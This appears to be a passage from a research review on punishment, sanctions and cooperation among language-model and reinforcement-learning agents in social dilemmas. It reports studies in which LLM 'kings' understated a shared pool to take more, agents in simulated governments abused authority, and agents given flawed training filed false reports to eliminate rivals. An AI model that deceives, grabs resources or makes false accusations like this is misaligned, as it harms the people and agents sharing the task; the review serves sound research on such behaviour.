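In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), the powerful agent has no duty to enforce anything, and no agent can fine another. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Ordinary members can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the harshest version, only the king knows the size of the pool and announces it to the others before they choose.

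The table gives the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds, with five games for each entry.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

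Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who announced the size of the pool. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of the 115 rounds Borah checked. The figure was usually too low, which leads the others to take less and leaves more for the king. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved the same when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, so the labels did not cause the greed.

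Bad arithmetic doesn't explain the collapses either. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king it took 96 per cent of what remained in the first round.

Borah adapted the game from an experiment in which 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. The paper says that the three peasants had left $13.41 in the pool, but a king can't take more than the pool holds. The numbers fit if each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken. In that case, the human kings had about $70 available and took roughly a quarter of it. On the same reading, GPT-4o took about a fifth. The people played only once, so they lost nothing later by emptying the pool, whereas the models stood to lose eleven more rounds. Most of the models still took more than the human kings did.

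S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, looked for abuse of office more broadly. Agents played government institutions under three invented constitutions, and a separate language model searched the transcripts for rule-breaking. GPT-5-mini abused its authority or traded favours in 30 to 75 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0 to 60 per cent. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the constitution matters more than the model, unless the model breaks the rules in nearly every run. The constitution called "socialist", with its shared authority and collective oversight, did best for both of these models, but the worst constitution differed between them. A single flagged passage marked a whole run as corrupt, so longer runs had more chances to be marked. Light safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe abuse.

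### Reports that remove a competitor

A group can also let all its members accuse each other and leave the penalty to the system. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this arrangement among agents that compete for reward in three environments. In the first, agents market products on social media and compete for users' votes. In the second, chatbots compete to give the answer that users prefer. The third is a fishery based on GovSim. Each environment has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products, and any agent can report another for breaking them.

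In the simplest reporting system, a single report removes the accused, who earns nothing for the rest of the game. Nobody checks the report, and making one costs nothing.

Half the agents in each game were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by giving Qwen3-Next-80B extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. The "good" agents received the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code.

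The bad agents broke the rules more often, as expected. They also filed false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot games, although nobody had told them to and the prompt asked them to follow the rules. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a rival, which the good agents never did. Because of the false reports, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The finding concerns models with a known training defect, so it doesn't show that ordinary models would do the same.

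In the fishery, the same bad agents reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. In the marketing game, removing any rival frees up votes, whether or not that rival follows the rules. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes harms all the others, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report it. But bad agents that were instead prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

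Some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate, because GPT-5-mini, the model that judged whether agents had broken the rules, tended to miss violations. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger judge, the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents.

### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four sturdier designs, all of which use a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to check reports before removing anyone. The designs differ in what happens to an agent whose report the checker rejects. The scores below compare how fast each design removes rule-breakers with how fast it removes agents that never broke a rule. Higher is better, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The bad agents in these games are the ones with the harmful training.

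| Design | Cost of a rejected report to the reporter | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | No check, no cost | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | None | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | Removal | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | Some influence | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | More influence each time | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

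Removing false reporters is too harsh when honest agents and the checker both make mistakes. In the chatbot game, it did worse than chance.

The reputation designs give each reporter a score instead. Reports against an agent add up, each weighted by the reporter's score, and the checker steps in only when the total reaches 2/3. That is also every agent's starting score, so a newcomer's report triggers a check by itself. In the version with growing penalties, a reporter with $v$ accepted and $f$ rejected reports has the score

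$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)},$$

where $k$ sets how heavily a false report counts. With $k = 3$, one rejected report halves the score from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent needs six accepted reports to recover. After two rejected reports it needs 18. In the simpler reputation design, two accepted reports always make up for one rejected report, so an agent can keep its standing by mixing true accusations with false ones. Growing penalties make that strategy fail sooner or later, while an honest agent that makes one mistake stays in the game with less influence.

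The version with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. But it was seldom the best against agents whose prompts directly encouraged them to abuse the reports. Removing false reporters usually worked better against those agents, because they made so many false reports that removal mostly affected the right agents.

Better accuracy didn't always take more of the checker's time. The design with growing penalties used less time than checking every report in 8 of the 12 combinations, because it ignored reporters with poor records. In the marketing and chatbot games in the table, it used 76 and 63 per cent as much time. In the worst case, it used 71 per cent more.

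### The price of an accusation

When members of a public goods game must pay to fine others, they have a reason to leave enforcement to someone else. Having to pay also discourages them from fining without a good reason, though not enough to prevent antisocial punishment. Free reports remove both effects. Ye and Steinhardt's reputation designs restore the second by charging only for reports that the checker rejects, so accurate enforcement stays free for the agents. Someone still has to pay for the checker, and agents that learned to fool it could defeat the system, a threat that Ye and Steinhardt did not test.

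A group needs more restraint when its members have more to gain from a false accusation. In an ordinary public goods game, if a group drives out a full contributor, the other members usually lose their share of that agent's tokens. But when agents compete for rank, they can benefit from punishing a contributor. In Niranjani and colleagues' game, for example, fining an innocent rival could save an agent from elimination. A salaried manager facing an election has a similar reason to fine its challengers.

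*Institutional AI* (2026) avoids this conflict of interest by taking enforcement away from the players. In its simulated market, an automated system checks for signs of collusion and issues fines and credits. It gains nothing from a false accusation, but it can act only on the signs its designers chose to monitor.

Enforcers are easier to check in public goods games than in markets or on social media, because the program running the game already has an exact record of what everyone contributed. The program could publish each of a manager's fines beside the target's contribution, or it could refund any fine on a full contributor and charge the manager for it. Running the hierarchical game with and without such a check would show whether managers abuse their power to fine, and whether workers vote out the ones that do.

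## Punishment strategies across generations of agents

Fining others uses up an agent's tokens, so an agent that leaves the fining to others ends up with more. If agents can see who earns most and copy them, punishing should gradually die out, and cooperation with it. Researchers use evolutionary simulations to study whether punishing survives despite this disadvantage. Each agent carries a strategy, such as contributing and fining anyone who doesn't. After playing, low earners switch to the strategy of someone who earned more, or they drop out and newcomers inherit a successful strategy. Willis and colleagues' simulated users copied one another in this way, but in games without sanctions.

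### Boyd and Richerson's model

The standard model comes from a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The payoffs are easiest to see in a later version by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. It has three types of player. Contributors pay into the pot but never punish, defectors do neither, and punishers contribute and also punish every defector. If $x$ is the share of contributors and $y$ the share of punishers, the payoffs are

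$$\begin{aligned}
\text{contributor:} &\quad b(x+y) - c\\
\text{defector:} &\quad b(x+y) - p\,y\\
\text{punisher:} &\quad b(x+y) - c - k(1-x-y)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $b$ is what each member gains when everyone contributes, and $c$ is the cost of contributing. A defector would lose $p$ if everyone else were a punisher, and a punisher would pay $k$ if everyone else were a defector.

Contributing earns more than defecting when $py > c$, where $y$ is the fraction of the group that punishes, $c$ is the cost of contributing, and $p$ is what a defector would lose if everyone punished. If $c = 1$ and $p = 3$, for example, more than a third of the group must be punishers. But punishers earn $k(1-x-y)$ less than contributors who don't punish, where $k$ sets the cost of punishing and $1-x-y$ is the fraction that defects. This is the second-order free-riding problem. The disadvantage is serious when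 defectors are common and almost disappears when they are rare. With $k = 1$, it falls from 0.3 when 30 per cent of the group defects to 0.01 when 1 per cent does.

Even a small disadvantage eventually eliminates punishers if agents copy only members of their own group. Boyd and colleagues add competition between groups, in which groups with fewer defectors tend to replace groups with more. Because punishing costs so little when defectors are rare, this competition can be enough to preserve it. *Model 11*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in code, also includes movement between groups and copying of higher earners. (*Model 11* is a useful place to see how many moving parts the result needs.)

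Punishment can survive in the 1992 model in two ways, even without competition between groups. First, punishers can recover what they spend. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' seven-player game, a lone punisher who spends 6 tokens to reform a free-rider is ahead after two rounds, though the other contributors benefit for free. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers can spread at first under these conditions but can't exceed a modest share of the population.

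The second way is to punish the non-punishers too. Boyd and Richerson call players who do this moralists. Where nearly everyone is a moralist, a contributor who stops punishing saves a little but is fined by the rest of the group, so the strategy is stable if the fines are large enough. The rule also has to cover people who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. The strategy works equally well for any behaviour moralists demand, including one that benefits nobody, which is why the paper's title includes "or anything else".

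### Diners with assigned strategies

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) give eight Llama-3-70B agents Boyd and Richerson's strategies. The agents play a diner's dilemma in groups of four. Each orders either a budget meal or a more expensive one it prefers, and the group splits the bill equally. A diner pays only a quarter of the extra cost of its expensive meal, so ordering one is a form of free-riding.

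The prompt assigns each agent one of four strategies:

- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then orders the budget meal from then on. It never punishes.
- An easy-going cooperator always orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes anyone who doesn't.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents that fail to punish.

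After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent from either group. It adopts the other agent's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}},$$

where $\pi_A$ is its own payoff and $\pi_B$ the other's. When the payoffs are equal, it switches half the time. When the other agent is 3 points ahead, it switches 95 per cent of the time.

Six simulations of ten meals each covered every combination of two starting populations and three settings for the fine. In the first setting, the model determined the cost of punishing and the loss to the target. In the other two, punishing cost 1 point and took either 3 or 6 points from the target.

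| Starting population | Model sets the fine | Fine takes 3 | Fine takes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 reluctant, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 3 reluctant, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist |

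Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that explicit fines lead to cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts. They suspect that the fines Llama chose for itself were too small, but they don't list those fines. Llama could also have overvalued the expensive meal or failed to include the fines in its calculations.

It's also uncertain whether cooperation collapsed in those two runs, because the team tracked agents' strategies and not the meals they ordered. After one punishment, a reluctant cooperator always orders the budget meal. Every group started with at least one punisher, so the original reluctant cooperators should all have switched to the budget meal after the first meal. But agents that copied them later may have ordered expensive meals, with no punishers left to punish them.

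With explicit fines, the first meal probably decided most of the outcome. In the group with one agent of each type, the moralist and the cooperator-punisher each fine the reluctant cooperator. The moralist then fines the easy-going agent for not punishing, and fines the cooperator-punisher for letting the easy-going agent off. If there are no other fines, punishment changes each agent's points as follows.

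| Strategy | Fine takes 3 | Fine takes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Moralist | −3 | −3 |
| Easy-going cooperator | −3 | −6 |
| Cooperator-punisher | −4 | −7 |
| Reluctant cooperator | −6 | −12 |

The reluctant cooperator ends up with the lowest payoff unless it valued its expensive meal highly, and the copying formula then makes its strategy less common. A larger fine also widens the moralist's lead over the other cooperators. These outcomes result from the assigned strategies and prices, as long as the agents follow their prompts.

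Llama's choice of meal matched its assigned strategy every time, and its decisions to punish were also highly reliable. Short descriptions of each agent's lifestyle, such as being a morning runner who needs nutritious food, made no difference. The study shows that a language model can play a punisher, or even a moralist, when prompted to. The model didn't choose its first strategy, and a formula determined whether it kept that strategy.

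The moralists' victories are weaker evidence than they look. Once nobody orders the expensive meal, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, and agents switch between the two strategies at random. In a population of eight, either strategy can easily disappear by chance. This would explain why moralists took over completely under the larger fine from one starting population, but under the smaller fine from the other. Each combination of fine and starting population had only one run, which took about two and a half hours, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their results preliminary.

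### A donor game over ten generations

In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the models wrote their own strategies for a donor game, which is not a public goods game because it has no common pot. Agents meet in pairs, and the donor in each pair decides how much of its resources to give up. The other agent receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a donor can benefit only if its generosity makes later partners more generous to it.

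Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, alternating between giving and receiving. They don't know how many rounds there will be. The six with the most resources survive into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions. This continues for ten generations. Before each donation, the donor sees what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

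Without any option to punish, donations grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and shrank with GPT-4o. Claude's results varied a lot between its five runs. In the three that succeeded, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources on average, and in the two that failed they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population's initial generosity needs to be above some threshold. Resources can double every round, so a small difference in early generosity leads to a very large difference in resources by round 12. If everyone always gave everything, the average would reach 30,720 units.

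In a further condition, donors could punish recipients by spending $x$ units to remove $2x$ from them, and the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too.

| Model | Final resources with the option to punish | Share of encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o | About the same | 1.65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Much lower | 14.29% |

The model that gained most from punishment hardly used it. Its agents punished in 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four times in 7,200, while Gemini's agents punished about a thousand times. The 7,200 encounters cover five runs of ten generations. In each generation, twelve agents formed six pairs a round and played the 12 rounds twice, to even out who received last.

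Four fines are too few to have taught Claude's populations to cooperate. The threat of fines may have led them to cooperate, as it did many of Fehr and Gächter's students, since the warning was in every agent's prompt. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. More of Claude's runs succeeded with the option to punish than without it, but there were only five of each, and a difference of a few percentage points in the opening donations was enough to separate success from failure. The paper calls the gain substantial in a figure caption but only "somewhat" of an increase in the main text.

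Gemini's losses are more convincing because there were enough fines to cause them. The survival rule may have encouraged these fines. Like the eliminations in Niranjani and colleagues' game, it gives agents near the cut-off a reason to make a rival poorer.

Donors could also punish a stingy recipient more cheaply by giving nothing, which saves the donor money and hurts only that recipient. In a public goods game, a member who stops contributing hurts everyone, so a targeted fine adds more there than it does here. The size of Claude's gain is therefore weak evidence of what fines would do for a group with a shared pot. It is probably still true in such a group that the same option can help one model and ruin another, and that a model that fines too readily can destroy more than it protects.

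As in Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games, agents need a longer record to tell a donor who refused to give to a free-rider from an ordinary free-rider. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to a single round, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer grew with Gemini. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite effect, so it's unclear how far this result extends beyond these models and this game.

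New agents could also include punishment in their strategies or leave it out, so this study comes closest of the group to testing whether punishment persists. But the punishment rates are averages over all ten generations, so they don't show whether Gemini's agents punished less in later generations or whether agents that punished were less likely to survive.

### A fishing village with changing norms

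In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied ten agents acting as villagers who fish from one lake. Each villager chooses how hard to fish, may pay to punish another, and sees how hard the others fished and how well off they are. The villagers then revise their individual strategies and vote on a community policy. The prompts don't explain how effort affects the catch or how fast the fish regrow, so the agents have to learn this from experience.

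The team ran the village in two forms, one with simple programs that follow numerical rules as villagers and one with language models. The paper's clearest result about punishment comes only from the simple programs, so it is not a finding about language models. When the team switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation faded and the fish ran out faster than in villages that kept punishment. The team presents this as a check that the simulation reproduces what researchers know about people.

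The simulation tests how punishment affects a village when punishing costs nothing, but it does not show that punishing would survive when programs copy more successful neighbours. The paper's list of parameters sets the cost of punishing at zero, so punishers have no disadvantage to overcome. A program that copies a neighbour also takes on only the neighbour's fishing effort, its view of a fair catch and how often it inspects others, but not how likely it is to punish an offender it finds.

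The paper also contradicts itself about who punishes. In the text, altruistic villagers fish less and punish more, while selfish ones fish more and leave punishment to others. In the parameter list, however, altruists punish a violation with a probability between 0 and 0.1, and selfish villagers with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The results don't show which version the team ran. Altruistic villages lasted longer when fish were scarce, but their lighter fishing could explain this under either version. If the parameter list is correct, they did so with very little punishment.

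The effect of punishment also depends on what counts as an offence. The lake holds up to 300 fish, and with slow growth it can replace at most 15 a round, or 1.5 per villager. Altruists start out believing that a fair catch is 4 to 8 fish, and selfish villagers 10 to 14. Villagers punish only catches above the group's norm, so at first even perfect enforcement would uphold a norm that empties the lake. This fits Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else".

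The team gave the language-model villagers starting attitudes instead of full strategies. An altruistic villager might begin with the idea of preserving the lake for future generations, and a selfish one with the idea of taking as much as possible before others do. None of the 16 starting ideas mentions punishment. Seven models played in villages of altruists, selfish villagers or a mixture, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each setting. A run ended early if the fish ran out or a villager starved.

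When fish were scarce, the larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, lasted longer if they started out altruistic. The smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting attitude. When fish were plentiful, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better with selfish villagers, because altruistic villagers sometimes fished too little and starved.

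Gupta and colleagues write that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different models, but their experiments with language models support at most the claim about social learning. They removed social learning and voting in turn, but never punishment, and they don't report how often the models punished. Even the evidence for social learning is mixed. Villages with neither social learning nor voting lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only social learning 17.6, and those with only voting 27.1. Villages of selfish agents with voting but no social learning lasted 38.2 rounds. Learning from successful neighbours can be harmful in a commons game because the villager who overfishes is the most successful for a while.

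The paper's examples of community policies contain one sign that the villagers considered penalties. DeepSeek-R1's villagers first call for everyone to fish at full effort, soon reduce this to 0.6, and by round 50 demand a strict range of effort "with penalties". GPT-4o's example policies also come down to 0.6, more slowly, but never mention penalties.

### How much the copying rule decides

| | Diners | Donor game | Fishing village with language models |
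|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | Assigned by prompt | Written by the model | Starting attitude assigned by prompt |
| Decision to punish | Follows the assigned strategy | Left to the model | Left to the model |
| How success spreads | A formula picks who copies whom | The richest half survive, and new agents adapt their strategies | Agents see others' results and revise their own strategies |

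These simulations are better at showing whether punishment would spread under a given copying rule than whether a model would choose to punish. In the extreme case, the diners, a few lines of code that followed the four strategies and used the stated fines would have produced nearly the same results as Llama. The exceptions are the two runs in which Llama set the fine itself, which are also the runs in which punishment disappeared.

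The copying rule could affect whether punishment spreads. The diners copy agents from either group, so a strategy that makes one group prosperous can spread to the other, a little like the competition in Boyd and colleagues' model. People in the 2006 experiment similarly moved to the sanctioning group after seeing that its members earned more. In the donor game, everyone belongs to one population and only the richest half survive, so an agent doesn't improve its own chance of surviving by imposing fines that benefit the others. Punishment might therefore appear useful to a model in one design and useless in the other, even if the model is equally inclined to punish in both.

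None of the three studies tests whether punishment lasts once it has succeeded. When everyone cooperates, punishers earn the same as cooperators who don't punish, so punishers can dwindle by chance and leave the population open to defectors. Boyd and colleagues' model keeps producing new defectors, which soon spread in a population that has lost its punishers. Among the diners, no new strategies appear, and reluctant cooperation can't return once the last agent has dropped it. The donor game introduces new strategies every generation. Claude's populations issued only four fines in 7,200 encounters, so they may have been cooperating with almost no agents prepared to punish. Ten generations are too few to tell whether that would have lasted.

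## Comparison with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

Researchers tested sanctions on artificial agents well before language models could play these games. These agents were small neural networks trained by deep multi-agent reinforcement learning (deep MARL). Each network starts with random weights and plays the same game thousands of times, while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the agent takes actions followed by high reward more often and actions followed by low reward less often.

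A fine reduces a reinforcement learner's reward, and enough fines make the fined action rarer, even though the network has no concept of punishment. A language-model agent instead receives the fine as a line of text in its prompt. Its weights stay the same, so the fine affects its behavior only if the model takes that line into account when it writes its next move. But the model doesn't have to learn what a fine is for, because it starts with knowledge and habits from its training text and later tuning.

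*Coopshift* (2026) separates the effects of training text from those of tuning. It compares 21 model versions from seven families, saved at successive stages of training, in seven social dilemmas that include a public goods game. In six of the seven families, showing agents more of the game's history reduced cooperation more in the tuned versions than in the version trained only on text. Most of this extra decline was already present after the first stage of tuning, in which the models learned to imitate example answers.

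### Why reward alone rarely produces enforcers

Reinforcement learning makes fines effective, but it discourages agents from imposing them, because the sender loses points at once and benefits only after the target has learned to behave differently. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises what an agent earns within one episode (one complete game), but a reward given to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only over many episodes. An agent that tries rewarding others at random therefore mostly learns that doing so loses points.

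Designers have dealt with this by giving agents an extra reason to sanction, or a learning rule that accounts for longer-term effects. Their experiments show whether sanctions work and last under those conditions, but not whether agents that maximize only their own reward would start to sanction.

### Envy as a reason to fine

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal earnings. They started from a formula that economists use to describe people. If $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earns and $N$ is the number of agents, its reward for learning becomes

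$$U_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

The term with $a$ lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead, which the team loosely calls envy. The term with $g$ lowers it when the agent is ahead, which they call guilt. In their version, the earnings are running totals in which older rewards count for less. The best results came with $a = 5$ and $g = 0.05$. In a group of five, an envious agent then loses 1.25 points for every point by which another agent leads.

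The agents moved around a grid and collected apples worth 1 point each. In Harvest, a commons game, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and never regrow in an area where agents have picked every apple. In Cleanup, a public goods game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Ordinary reinforcement learners did badly in both games.

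One envious agent among five was enough to make Harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too many apples and they learned to take fewer. Envy had no such benefit in Cleanup, because a fine can teach an agent to stop picking apples but not to go and clean the river. Guilt worked better there. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group earned far more, without relying on fines.

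Envious agents punish whoever is ahead, and in Harvest the agents ahead are usually those overharvesting. When the team delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting, its benefit disappeared. In a separate two-player game, one player started with twice as many apples without having done anything wrong, and envious agents pressed a button that destroyed those apples, although they gained nothing. The fines in Harvest are therefore weak evidence of a norm against overharvesting.

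Each fine also removed 51 points from the group's total, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed a huge amount of what the group had gathered. The lone enforcer kept fining even though the other four agents left the work to it. But the researchers had fixed its level of envy and training could not lower it, so the experiment can't show whether enforcers would keep fining despite second-order free-riding.

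### Learning whom to punish

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, removed the cost of enforcement by paying a bounty. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry types was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry became worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it very hard for agents to learn which type was poisonous.

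The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see. When one agent punished another, the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The punisher received a bounty of 35 points, for a net gain of 15, only if the target was marked.

Without a taboo, the agents soon stopped punishing and never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When that berry was taboo, they first became skilled at punishing marked agents and only then began to avoid it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made them learn both behaviors more reliably. They spent less time poisoned, and their punishment stayed accurate once they had learned it, whereas some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents. The team's explanation is that the pointless taboo gave agents more practice at enforcement.

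Groups with both taboos earned significantly more in the third and fourth tenths of training, after correction for multiple comparisons, but not at the end. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), likewise presents pointless rules as a help in learning to enforce useful ones. But because enforcers receive a bounty, the study doesn't test second-order free-riding or whether agents will enforce rules at their own expense. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, by contrast, an agent loses its token even when it fines the right player.

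In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned from one another what counted as an offence, whereas in Köster and colleagues' study this was set by the program. Each agent saw a public record of who had punished whom, and used it to train a second network to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent earned a bonus for punishing behaviour that its network predicted the group would disapprove of, and lost twice as much for punishing any other behaviour.

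In one of the two games, agents could replant berry patches in any of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. The group therefore did best by agreeing on a single colour, but every agent preferred eating to planting. In the other game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean. Agents with the new design settled on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than ordinary learners, and earned more, not counting the bonus. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain must have come from better-targeted punishment.

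Ordinary learners also hit one another often, partly to drive rivals away from food. Punishment can thus appear without a designed motive, as a way of competing. The false reports by Ye and Steinhardt's badly trained language models served the same purpose.

The norms lasted only because the researchers stopped training the prediction network after a set time. When training continued, earnings rose quickly and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the network may have lost the ability to recognise an offence once agents stopped committing it, or that stray punishments of cooperators may have trained it to classify them as offenders. Some groups also settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, consistent with Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else".

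More recent work still treats the motive to punish as a design problem. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, point out that constant punishing can harm the punisher. Their method adjusts how likely an agent is to punish, and how harshly, based on the severity of the offence. They report more cooperation than with earlier methods.

### Paying others to cooperate

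Yang and colleagues' agents could only reward. Each agent has one network that chooses its moves and another, with weights $\eta^i$, that decides how much to pay the others for theirs. The other agents learn from those payments and end up with new weights $\hat\theta^j$. The paying agent then changes its payments in the direction that raises its own earnings from the game, $J^i$:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^{j}\right)^{T}\nabla_{\hat\theta^{j}}J^i.$$

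The first factor measures how a small change in the payments would alter what agent $j$ learns. The second measures how that change in agent $j$ would affect agent $i$'s earnings. A separate term charges agent $i$ for what it pays out. The rule lets an agent account for benefits that arrive only after the recipient has learned, which ordinary reinforcement learning misses.

One test put two agents in a room with a lever and a door. One agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever, and the other can then leave through the door and collect 10. Ordinary learners never solved it. Agents that could reward one another but learned in the ordinary way solved it in only some of 20 runs. Pairs trained with the new learning rule consistently came close to the maximum total of 9 points. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river, while the other picked nearly all the apples and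 rewarded the first for cleaning.

Payments were sometimes misdirected or unfair. Late in training on Cleanup, the apple picker paid a scripted test agent that aimed at the waste and missed. Its real partner had already learned to clean successfully, so the apple picker may have forgotten how to tell a hit from a miss. When only one of two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could pay, that player defected while paying the other to cooperate.

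These successes don't carry over to a larger public goods game. An agent at the door can gain 10 points by offering a little more than 1. In the seven-player game described at the start, a selfish player needs 15.4 tokens in compensation to contribute all 20 of its own, but each other member gains only about 4.6 from that contribution, so a member who paid the compensation alone would lose nearly 11 tokens. The six together would gain 27.4, enough to cover the payment, but each would prefer the others to pay it.

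### The two literatures side by side

| | Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning | Prompted language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Default contribution | Little, when they learn only from their own reward | From almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the model and prompt |
| Sanctions without being told to | Attacks on competitors; reliable enforcement only with an added motive or a special learning rule | Common where the rules offer them, but often badly aimed |
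| Fines or rewards | Whichever the designer provides | More rewards than fines where both were available |
| Response to being sanctioned | Learn over many games to avoid the punished action | Weak in fixed groups |
| Second-order free-riding | Avoided by design, through envy, a bounty or a bonus | Possible wherever members pay for fines; copies of one model may all punish or all abstain |

A reinforcement learner's default contribution is measured after long training on the game itself, while a language model has usually had no such training. The language model's generosity resembles a person's first-round contribution more than a learned strategy.

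None of the four older studies let agents choose between fines and rewards, so they can't show whether the language models' preference for rewards is unusual. Punishment is just as hard to compare, because what an agent gives up to punish varies between games. To take 50 points from an offender, an agent gives up 1 point in Harvest but about 17 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Köster and colleagues' agents earn points by punishing instead of losing them.

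The gap in response to fines may partly reflect how the experiments were designed. The trained agents had millions of steps in which to learn from punishment, while Teo's language models had ten rounds and prompts that may not have told them about the fines. A fairer test would freeze the trained agent's weights too, so that both kinds of agent had only their memory of that game to go on. It would then fine the trained agent for something new and check whether its behaviour changed before the game ended.

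### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language-model agents and agents trained by deep reinforcement learning differ in both how they start and how they learn, so the effects of these two differences are hard to separate. Training a language model by reinforcement learning on the games helps to separate them, because the agent starts with a language model's dispositions but its weights change in response to reward.

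In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several openly available models in three two-player dilemmas. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the other two, players divided items that they valued differently, either silently or after exchanging messages. When each model learned only from its own reward, average earnings in all three games fell to the level of greedy play, even though the models were initially cooperative. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which had not had this training and cooperated too readily.

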